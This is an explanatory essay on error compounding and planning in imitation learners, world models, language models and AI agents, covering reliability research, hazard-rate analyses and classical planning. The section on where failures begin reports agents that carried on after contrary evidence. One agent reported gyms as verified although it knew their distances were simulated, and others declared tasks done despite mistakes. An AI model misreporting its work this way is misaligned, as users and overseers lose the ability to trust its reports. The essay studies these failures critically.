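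Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives conditions under which plain behaviour cloning avoids the quadratic penalty. Training must minimise the log loss on the expert's actions, which is also how developers train language models to predict text, and the expert's policy must be among those that training can produce. For a deterministic expert and a fixed number of demonstrations, the upper bound on the shortfall then grows with the horizon as follows:

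| | Total reward has a fixed range | Each step can bring a full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | No growth | T |
| Separate policy for each step | T | T² |

Most modern systems are in the top row, since the same neural network makes the decision at every step. The older argument added up the chance of an error at each of the T steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Until their first disagreement, a deterministic learner and expert visit the same states, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever one is in control. Performance on the expert's recordings therefore directly bounds how often the learner will leave the expert's path.

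The result is weaker for an expert who chooses at random among several actions. If each step can bring a full reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*. With the total reward scaled to a fixed range, the imitators came about as close to the expert on long runs as on short ones. In simplified text-generation tests, performance also depended little on length, though the results were less clear.

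The condition most likely to fail in practice is probably that the available policies include the expert's. A linear controller that sees 475 pixels can't exactly reproduce a human driver, so the theorem doesn't cover the kart experiment. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies cases where no available policy matches the expert's. In the worst case, next-token prediction can amplify the error of the best available policy by a factor proportional to the horizon, and the paper suggests that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better. DAgger may still be very useful in such cases, even though it has no general advantage under Foster and colleagues' conditions.

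### Rolling a world model forward

A *world model* predicts how the environment will change after an action. To predict further ahead, software can feed each predicted state back into the model, as with the weather model.

If the model is off by at most δ at each step, and the environment multiplies any existing deviation by L, then after k steps the deviation is at most δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). For a ball settling into a bowl, L might be 0.9, and the deviation never exceeds 10δ. With L = 1, it can reach 50δ after fifty steps. For a ball rolling off a hilltop, L might be 1.1, and the bound after fifty steps is about 1,160δ. Whether a given one-step accuracy is good enough therefore depends on the environment.

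The *simulation lemma* bounds the error in the predicted return of a policy. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states it for a discount rate γ and known rewards:

|J*(π) − J_M(π)| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × E‖P − P*‖₁

J*(π) is the true expected return, J_M(π) is the return the model predicts, and V_max is the largest possible return. The last term is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true next-state probabilities, averaged over the situations the policy meets in the real environment. With γ = 0.99, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100, which is roughly how many steps ahead still count. If the summed differences average 0.001, the predicted return is off by at most 10% of V_max. As a share of V_max, the error bound grows in proportion to the horizon.

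Learned models have a much worse reputation than this suggests. Jiang proposes that this is because developers often train them with a loss that doesn't make the lemma's error term small. The lemma requires accurate probabilities, but many models output a single next state, and training minimises its distance from the real one. If a ball bounces left half the time and right half the time, the prediction with the smallest mean squared distance is a ball in the middle. This never occurs, so the next prediction starts from an impossible state. Jiang cites Talvitie (2017), in which models trained on raw pixels easily produced such "illegal" states. But small distances are good enough when nearby states have similar values, as in standard linear control problems.

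Richard Sutton, co-author of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, uses the term *one-step trap* for the belief that an agent can learn only one-step predictions and derive all longer-term predictions by iterating them. He accepts that perfect one-step predictions would be enough. But errors in imperfect ones compound, and in a random environment the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two outcomes per step, thirty steps give more than a billion possible futures. This growth is less of a problem when evaluating one fixed policy, because a program can average a thousand random rollouts instead of following every one, but sampling doesn't correct the model's errors.

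Sutton's remedy is to learn models of whole courses of action. Such a model might predict directly that taking the airport train gets the passenger to the terminal in 25 minutes, with some chance of a delay. A model that worked minute by minute would need 25 predictions, each using the one before. But the developer needs data about each course of action, and the model of the whole trip can't predict what happens if the passenger gets off halfway.

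A developer can also keep the one-step model but train it on multi-step results. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, popularised a loss that replays recorded actions through the model and compares predicted with actual rewards. Jiang proves that this loss can favour a wrong model. The counterexample resembles a railway station where the train leaves from platform 1 or 2 with equal probability, a display shows which, and a passenger who picks the right platform gets a reward of 1. In the recorded data, passengers picked at random.

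The true model draws a platform at random, so its predicted reward is wrong half the time and its mean squared error is 1/2. A false model in which either choice always gives a reward of 1/2 has an error of only 1/4. Training would therefore select the false model, even though a passenger who reads the display always gets a return of 1 and the false model predicts 1/2.

### Must token-by-token generation diverge?

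Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same mathematics to argue that language models have a basic flaw. In posts from 2023, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defined e as the probability that a generated token leaves the tree of "correct" answers. An answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He accepted that training can reduce e, but thought that eliminating the problem requires models that don't generate text token by token.

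Even if all its premises hold, the argument doesn't establish the length at which answers become unreliable. If e is 1%, half of all answers would be wrong by the 69th token, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that models write coherent pages. If e is one in a million, it would take about 693,000 tokens for half to be wrong. To predict failure at a useful length, LeCun would have to estimate e as well as claim that it isn't zero.

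Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the argument's premises as a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. This assumption greatly affects the predicted accuracy. Suppose the average error rate is 1% per token, but 90% of questions are easy and cause no errors, while the other 10% have an error rate of 10% per token. If errors were independent, about 37% of 100-token answers would be correct. The true figure is about 90%, because all the easy questions are answered correctly and almost none of the hard ones are.

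In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead drop the assumption of a constant error rate. They divide an answer's n tokens into k *key tokens*, which depend on distant context or on facts, and n − k easy ones. The chance of a correct answer is then (1 − e_key)ᵏ(1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. The split alone changes little. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and cause all the errors, and the average error rate is still 1%, the chance of a correct answer is still below one in 20,000. The decay slows only if k grows more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but they haven't fitted the model to data. They cite a figure that about 9% of tokens are key, which doesn't show how k changes with length.

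In the interview, Lex Fridman asked whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun answered that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but that there are far too many other possible prompts to cover. Imitation learners have the same problem with unfamiliar situations. I think this objection is more serious than the (1 − e)ⁿ argument because it applies to short answers as well as long ones.

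The assumption that nothing corrects an error is hardest to defend when a model can check its work. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes "snowballing errors" as mainly a weakness of generating text one token at a time, and only part of the concern about whether such models can plan. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes the assumption in its mathematics: extending two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens can't undo an error. That is reasonable if every sentence of the output has to be true, but it fits poorly when only the final answer counts and a model can write down a wrong sum in its rough working, notice it and recalculate.

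A prompt can also have many correct answers. LeCun's tree allows for this, but in some versions of the argument, any departure from typical text counts as a failure. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* disputes this. If two travel agents write up the same itinerary and each choose at random between two equally good wordings at 100 points, the chance that their texts match is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, yet both can be correct.

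### What repair does to the numbers

Miranda suggests comparing the exponential model with one that has two states, on track and off track. An agent that is on track goes off with probability e at each step, and an agent that is off track gets back with probability r. Starting on track, its chance of being on track after t steps is:

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ᵗ

With e = 1%, this gives the following chances.

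| Steps | No repair | r = 1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

Without repair, the chance of success falls towards zero as the task gets longer, but with repair it levels off at r/(e + r). Miranda asks which curve fits real systems that have a reliable checker, but reports no results.

Checking each step before it takes effect can let an agent complete longer tasks. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and the agent tries again whenever the checker finds an error. The error rate per accepted step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 68 steps to 686. The probability of success still declines exponentially with task length, but about ten times more slowly.

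An agent can repair only the errors that it can undo. If it makes an error on 1% of steps and one error in ten is permanent, it has a 0.1% chance of making a permanent error at each step. Its chance of avoiding permanent errors over 1,000 steps is then about 37%, however good it is at fixing the others. A developer who can run only a few careful checks should put them before steps such as cancelling a ticket, and let the agent correct mistakes such as a mistyped search by itself.

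## How do errors build up in real runs?

The formula pᵗ assumes that a system is as likely to fail at step 90 as at step 1, whatever has happened in between. Testing this assumption on language models requires a task whose steps are about equally hard throughout, and the running-sum task used by Sinha and colleagues comes close to that.

### The running sum

This test isolates execution by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. In the simplest version, the model looks up the number assigned to one word each turn, from −99 to 99, and adds it to a running total.

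Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, requiring them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per turn, which is lower than its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

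Single-turn accuracy fell as runs went on. The scoring checks whether each answer correctly updates the model's own previous total, so an old mistake doesn't count twice. If the total should be 47 but the model has reported 46, and the next word is worth 10, 56 counts as correct.

The growing length of the transcript and the model's own mistakes in it were both likely causes of the drop in accuracy. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the transcript with artificial ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did worse than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone explains some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

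Larger models are much better at handling long runs, but not at handling earlier errors in them. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they got worse as the share of wrong answers in it rose. This may be because developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a user gives a model correct examples to copy.

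With thinking switched on, however, the Qwen3 models became reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering, and were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none was. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, so they presumably added up the words afresh. In models without thinking, deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning, but telling the models to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

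Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than about six. The table gives the results for four leading models of 2025 that reason before they answer, along with the constant error rate that would produce each result.

| Model | Words in one turn | Implied errors per step |
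|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The implied rates are rough because a model can split a long sum into parts instead of working through it step by step. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that success at adding numbers doesn't guarantee success at tasks with many possible actions. However, they also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including the simulated shop WebShop.

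### Does self-conditioning persist in newer models?

The models in the table are more than a year old, but several 2026 studies that test the same mechanism on other tasks suggest that it persists. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports experiments on ten leading commercial and open-weight models. Wrong answers in the context made the models fail problems they could otherwise solve, and the more failed attempts the context contained, the more likely the models were to repeat them. This happened even when the experimenters had picked the wrong answers at random. Training on problems with artificial errors in the context made models considerably more robust but didn't eliminate the problem.

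These results seem to conflict with the finding that earlier mistakes don't affect the Qwen3 thinking models. A plausible explanation is that the running-sum task makes it unusually easy for a model to ignore its earlier answers, because all the words are still there to add up again. But an agent halfway through rebooking a journey can't work out its current position from the original request, because it has already changed some of the tickets.

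*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) applies a similar design to long answers containing many separate claims. Changing how many of a model's earlier claims were correct changed its later accuracy. As in the running sum, accuracy also fell with length when the share of correct claims stayed fixed.

A failed action in the transcript can make a small model more likely to repeat that action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) covers six small models that call software tools. Before a failed call, the models' most likely next output never matched that call. When the transcript included the failed call and its error message, the output matched the call token for token in 19% of cases. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error, so it came mainly from the text of the call itself.

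### Is the failure rate constant?

If each error makes later errors more likely, an agent should become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Statisticians describe this with the *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, given that the agent hasn't failed so far. The hazard is constant for a radioactive atom, but rises for a car part as it wears out.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time (its 50% time horizon). An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days. Ord checked this model against METR's results on software tasks. Claude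 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for humans.

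The difference is large at high reliability. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours completes tasks of up to about nine minutes with 99% reliability. With k = 0.6, that limit falls to about 31 seconds, but the agent completes 20% of forty-hour tasks instead of 6%. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull does. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

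### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

A curve of success against task length compares different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half the tasks at every length are routine, with a constant 5% chance of failure per hour, and the other half are hard, with a constant 50% chance.

| Task length | Routine tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
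|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 90.3% | 25.0% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 4 hours | 81.5% | 6.3% | 43.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 hours | 66.3% | 0.4% | 33.4% | 5.5% |

The apparent hazard falls from 27.5% to 5.5% because nearly all the runs that last seven hours are on routine tasks. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 fits the success rates, the hazard within tasks could have any k from 0.6 upwards, depending on the mix of task difficulties. So it could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty, and the fitted k was 0.532. Hamilton's estimates, however precise, therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

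Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. The agent in the example above completes 57.6% of two-hour tasks. If these tasks were all equally hard, it would succeed in both of two runs 33% of the time. It actually does so 43.9% of the time, because it tends to succeed twice on the routine tasks. Its success rate on four-hour tasks is also 43.9%. The two rates must be equal if the hazard is constant within each task, because surviving two hours twice is then as likely as surviving four hours once. If the hazard rose within each task, a single four-hour run would be harder than two separate two-hour runs, and the success rate for pairs would match that of single tasks shorter than four hours. If the hazard fell, it would match that of single tasks longer than four hours.

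Zhao applied this comparison to two public releases of METR's runs. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, all the intervals based on runs from separate batches were inconsistent with a falling or constant hazard. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five strong models that had enough such runs. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed a person doing, and excluded those with estimated times, none of the ten strongest models in that release clearly showed this result.

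The method depends on several assumptions, which the data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. A shared server fault that spoils several runs at once would break this.
- The mixture of difficulties is the same for short and long tasks, and a harder task multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout.
- The overall success curve has the log-logistic shape that METR uses.
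- Decisions about which tasks to run again and which runs to exclude don't distort the mixture, and neither does combining tasks from several sources.
- A task that takes a person one hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

The prefix assumption is probably the hardest to accept. A two-hour programming job may require an idea that no one-hour job requires, and the agent may fail because it never has that idea, even if no errors build up. Zhao recognises this and says METR's data fit either account. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, although Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The negative conclusion about single-run curves is the safer part, because it follows from standard results on mixtures and anyone can reproduce the effect with a table like the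 one above.

If the hazard rises within a task because the transcript fills with errors, splitting a long job into sessions with clean transcripts should help. Splitting does not help by itself if the hazard is constant.

A more direct approach is to score every step of one task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It never got the counter wrong in 20 runs. The hazard of misjudging whether a code was a repeat rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognise late in a run. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly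 reported as repeats. So the hazard can stay constant for one part of a task while rising for another, and the rise may simply reflect how much the model has to remember.

### Where do failures begin?

An agent's final error may result from a much earlier fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs back to its origin, which they defined as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the origin to the visible failure was 67% of the run.

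In 42% of the 95 runs, the failure began with a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, it began when an agent made something up, such as a fact it never looked up. By the time of the failure, 68 runs (72%) contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of them. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

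Anthropic's language model Claude did all of this annotation, and Wang and colleagues had no people repeat it to measure agreement. They did compare the origins Claude marked with the "decisive" steps that people had previously marked in the 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, and Claude's origin was later in only 11 runs. The runs come from older systems, mainly Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, in which several language-model agents work as a team, so the percentages may not apply to agents of late 2026.

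The figures come only from failed runs. When an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects itself, the run often succeeds and is excluded, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Looking for the earliest relevant fault also tends to place the origin of a failure early in the run.

Some failures had little to do with accumulated error. The larger collection, which includes runs that Claude didn't annotate, has 58 Magentic-One runs. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the harness (the software around the model) then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

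*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger sample that includes successful runs. The 2,518 runs cover repairing software, operating a computer through a text terminal, and analysing biological data, with models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models then sorted the mistakes by type.

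After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs failed to solve the task. In 38.5%, the agent never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on regardless, for example by making new errors or declaring the task done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of these three outcomes a "failure signature", but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. Many failures therefore fit the picture of one early error ruining the rest of the run, but a large share do not.

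Errors were much more common right after other errors. In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues read this as errors spreading from one step to the next, but nobody injected errors into these runs as Sinha and colleagues did in theirs, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If errors never influenced each other, but 90% of runs had a 1% error rate per step and the other 10% had a 50% error rate, a step would still be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one. Some errors in real runs surely do cause others, but the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how many.

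The environment seems to affect recovery greatly. In software repair, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes yet still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. In terminal work, they usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues call these recovery results "directional" because they rest on smaller samples, and the draft is missing some of the supporting analysis. If the pattern holds, it may help explain why the agents that Wang and colleagues studied repaired so little, since most of them were answering questions and had no tests to expose their mistakes.

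### Which failures would better step accuracy fix?

Greater accuracy directly reduces slips. If the rebooking agent has a sound plan and all the information it needs but sometimes types the wrong date, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of job it can complete. It also leaves fewer mistakes in the transcript for later steps to copy. GPT-5's long sums show how many steps an accurate model can complete when the plan is right and every step is simple.

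Making each step more accurate can't fix a plan that is wrong from the start. Suppose an agent starts with a hopeless plan in 20% of runs, and in the rest it must take fifty steps, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error. It succeeds in 48% of runs. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 76%, but even eliminating these errors would raise it only to 80%. A stronger model may also choose better plans, but a single-step benchmark doesn't measure this.

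Correcting memory failures requires a reliable record of the current state. In a follow-up experiment, Serval secretly raised the counter in the transcript by 10. Adding one at each step was still trivial, but the wrong count persisted in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. An outside program had access to the true count, and an agent's developer can arrange this more easily for ticket numbers and payments than for a judgement about which route is best.

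Adding information can also cause errors. Listing the codes that had already appeared helped the model recognise repeats, but it made the previously perfect counter fail in all 20 runs. Inserting irrelevant text before each record had the same effect on the counter. A developer who adds reminders should therefore keep them short and test what else they change.

False beliefs need checking against evidence from outside the model. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a widely cited finding that models which review their own reasoning without an outside signal don't reliably improve it and can make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which this kind of self-review is especially bad at finding. If that is right, models will still need outside checks as their step accuracy improves. Claude judged that an independent reviewer who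 read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures in the study by Wang and colleagues, but nobody reran the tasks with such a reviewer to see how many failures it would have prevented.

The reviewer has to be good at finding mistakes in runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and on software repair and terminal work, none found the exact step more than a third of the time. A small model they trained for this did better. When it picked the most promising of several attempts at each task, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Picking the best attempt works only if at least one attempt succeeded and the failed ones did no lasting damage.

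To recover from a planning failure, an agent needs a new plan that also drops the false belief behind the old one. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents responded to problems 34 times, usually by retrying or replanning, but never fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agent ended up in the same loop. Going back to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error after going back.

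## What does planning require, and how do planning algorithms supply it?

A small delivery problem shows what a system needs to make a good plan. A self-driving van starts at a depot and has to fetch a parcel from a warehouse five minutes away, then drive back past the depot to deliver it to a customer who lives in the opposite direction, across a river. The drive from the depot to the customer takes 10 minutes by a bridge or 25 by a ring road.

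### What the van needs

- A world model. Without one, the software can't tell that the parcel moves only if it is in the van, so it may drive straight to the customer and arrive with nothing to deliver. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small model of the world on which to test actions before taking them.
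- A way to compare distant outcomes. The best first move takes the van away from the customer, so software that scores each move by how much closer it brings the van will never choose it.
- *Search*. A model predicts the result of a sequence of actions, but something still has to pick which sequences to examine. Without search, the van has a perfect map and no route.
- Memory. Once the doors close, the van's cameras no longer show the parcel, and software that relies on the current image might go back for it. World models built from video generators have a similar weakness. As Mint explains, if one of them generates a supermarket aisle, the neighbouring aisles don't exist for it.
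- *Subgoals*. If the job takes 20 steps with three options at each, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. Aiming first for "the parcel is in the van" at step ten leaves two searches of 59,049 sequences each. But a subgoal can also mislead, for instance if the fastest way to fetch the parcel uses up the charge needed to deliver it.
- Revision. If the bridge is closed when the van arrives, a system that can't change its plan will wait there or report a delivery that never happened.

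Some tasks need only part of this list. A chess program receives the whole board position, so it needs little memory, and a three-step errand needs no subgoals.

### Why is planning hard?

If a system has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, there are bᵈ possible sequences. Ten options and ten steps give ten billion sequences, which a computer can check in under three hours at a million per second. Fifteen steps would take it almost 32 years. Many sequences lead to the same state, so a program can save work by recognising states it has already reached, but the number of states can also be enormous. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10⁴⁷ states and shogi, or Japanese chess, has about 10⁷¹.

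Better software can't remove this difficulty in general. STRIPS, a formalism from 1971, describes a state as a set of true facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which are the facts it makes true or false. Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most researchers believe that no algorithm can solve them all in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

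Bylander's argument that modest memory is enough also shows why planning can take so long. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state S₁ to state S₂, a program can try every state S₃ as a midpoint and repeat the check on each half. Thirty halvings reduce a billion steps to one, so the program stores only about thirty midpoints at a time, but it may have to try an astronomical number of combinations of them.

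The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. It gets easier if no action ever makes a fact false. Facts then only accumulate, so a plan never needs more steps than there are facts, but finding one is still NP-complete (among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly). If, in addition, no action requires a fact to be false, a program can find a plan in polynomial time.

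Finding the shortest plan can be hard even when finding some plan is easy. In the blocks world, a classic test in which a planner rearranges stacks of toy blocks, the planner can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks. But Bylander cites a proof that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard. These are all worst-case results, and he deliberately left aside heuristic methods that solve most cases quickly. Planning an ordinary delivery round may be much easier than the worst case.

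Hidden information makes planning harder still. If the van's software has no information about which of ten roads are open, there are 1,024 possibilities. At any moment, the software's information amounts to the set of possibilities not yet ruled out, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ such sets. Most would never come up, but a complete plan still needs a branch for every observation the van might make.

### Why is a reward at the end so hard to learn from?

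A planner that has the rules can compute what its actions will do. Without the rules, a learner has to find this out by trying actions, and how long that takes depends greatly on when it gets feedback.

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses, with no sign of progress before then. Someone who presses at random has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance on each attempt. The first success takes about 21 million presses on average, and every attempt before it ends in the same failure, so there is nothing to learn from. If the lock clicked after each correct press and ignored wrong ones, someone who switched buttons after a wrong press would open it in 30 presses on average.

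Ladosz et al. (2022) review ways to explore when rewards are this rare. One is to add a reward for reaching new states. That would help if the lock displayed the number of correct presses so far, but not if every failed attempt looked the same. Another is imitation, which would need only a single recording of someone opening the lock.

A model of the mechanism would help just as much. A program could use it to work backwards from the open lock, finding which button opens it from position 19, then which button leads from position 18 to position 19, and so on. This takes at most 40 checks, two for each position, and the program then needs only 20 presses to open the lock.

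### Classical planners

A classical planner receives a written description of the problem and searches it for a plan. The usual language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file lists the kinds of objects, facts and actions, and another gives the starting facts and the goal. The action of loading a parcel might look like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x - place)
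  :precondition (and (at ?p ?x) (at ?v ?x))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?v) (not (at ?p ?x))))
```

The load action requires the van and the parcel to be at the same place. Afterwards, the parcel is in the van and no longer at that place. The drive and unload actions have similar entries.

Many planners use *heuristic search* to avoid trying every sequence. For each state it reaches, the planner adds g, the number of steps so far, to h, an estimate of the number still needed. It then continues from the state with the lowest total. A common way to compute h is to use the easy case that Bylander identified and assume that actions never make a fact false, so once the van has been somewhere, it still counts as being there.

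On the delivery problem, leaving out the ring road, the search goes as follows.

1. At the start, the simplified problem has a four-step solution: drive to the warehouse, load, drive from the depot to the customer, unload. So h is 4. The real plan takes five steps because the van has to drive back to the depot.
2. The van can drive to the warehouse or to the customer. After either move, g is 1 and h is 4, for a total of 5.
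3. If the planner tries the customer's house first, the only way on is back to the depot. It has already reached that state in fewer steps, so it drops this branch.
4. From the warehouse, loading the parcel gives g = 2 and h = 3. The total stays at 5 through the rest of the route until the van unloads.

Here h is the length of the shortest solution to the simplified problem. If h is never higher than the true number of remaining steps, a standard algorithm called A* returns a shortest plan. Computing h is NP-complete in general, so many planners use a rougher estimate and accept plans that may be longer than necessary.

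A classical planner needs a complete and correct description of the problem, but no practice and no reward beyond the stated goal. If the bridge closes, the software can delete that road from the facts and plan again. But if a parked lorry blocks the warehouse gate and the description has no fact for blocked gates, the planner will keep returning the same plan through the blocked gate.

### Dynamic programming

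Dynamic programming can handle uncertain outcomes. It assigns each state a value V, the expected return from acting as well as possible from then on. The *Bellman equation* relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The sum covers every possible pair of next state s′ and reward r, each weighted by its probability, and max picks the action with the highest result. Each such calculation is called a *backup*.

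Suppose the van is at the depot with the parcel on board, and there is a 70% chance that the bridge is open. The reward is −1 per minute, and γ is 1. If the van drives to the bridge and finds it closed, it returns to the depot after 10 minutes and takes the ring road. The dispatcher can phone the bridge office first, which takes a minute.

| Action | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the bridge | 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−10 − 25) | −17.5 |
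| Take the ring road | −25 | −25 |
| Phone, then choose | −1 + 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−25) | −15.5 |

The value of this state is −15.5, and the best action is to phone, even though this doesn't move the van. Phoning comes out best only because the state includes what the dispatcher knows about the bridge. Five minutes earlier, at the warehouse with the parcel loaded, the value is −5 − 15.5 = −20.5, assuming the van phones only from the depot. The program doesn't have to examine the later choices again because the depot's value already includes them.

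*Value iteration* starts with a guessed value for every state and repeats these backups until the values stop changing. It needs the probability and reward of every transition, and it has to visit every state. A delivery problem with 100 places, one van and one parcel has about 10,000 states, since the van can be at any place and the parcel can be at any place or in the van. With ten parcels there are about 10²² states, far too many to visit.

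### From AlphaZero to MuZero

Programs for chess and Go can't list every position either. They search only part of the tree and estimate how good the position is where they stop. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to make these estimates by playing chess, shogi and Go against itself. The estimates made its search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million.

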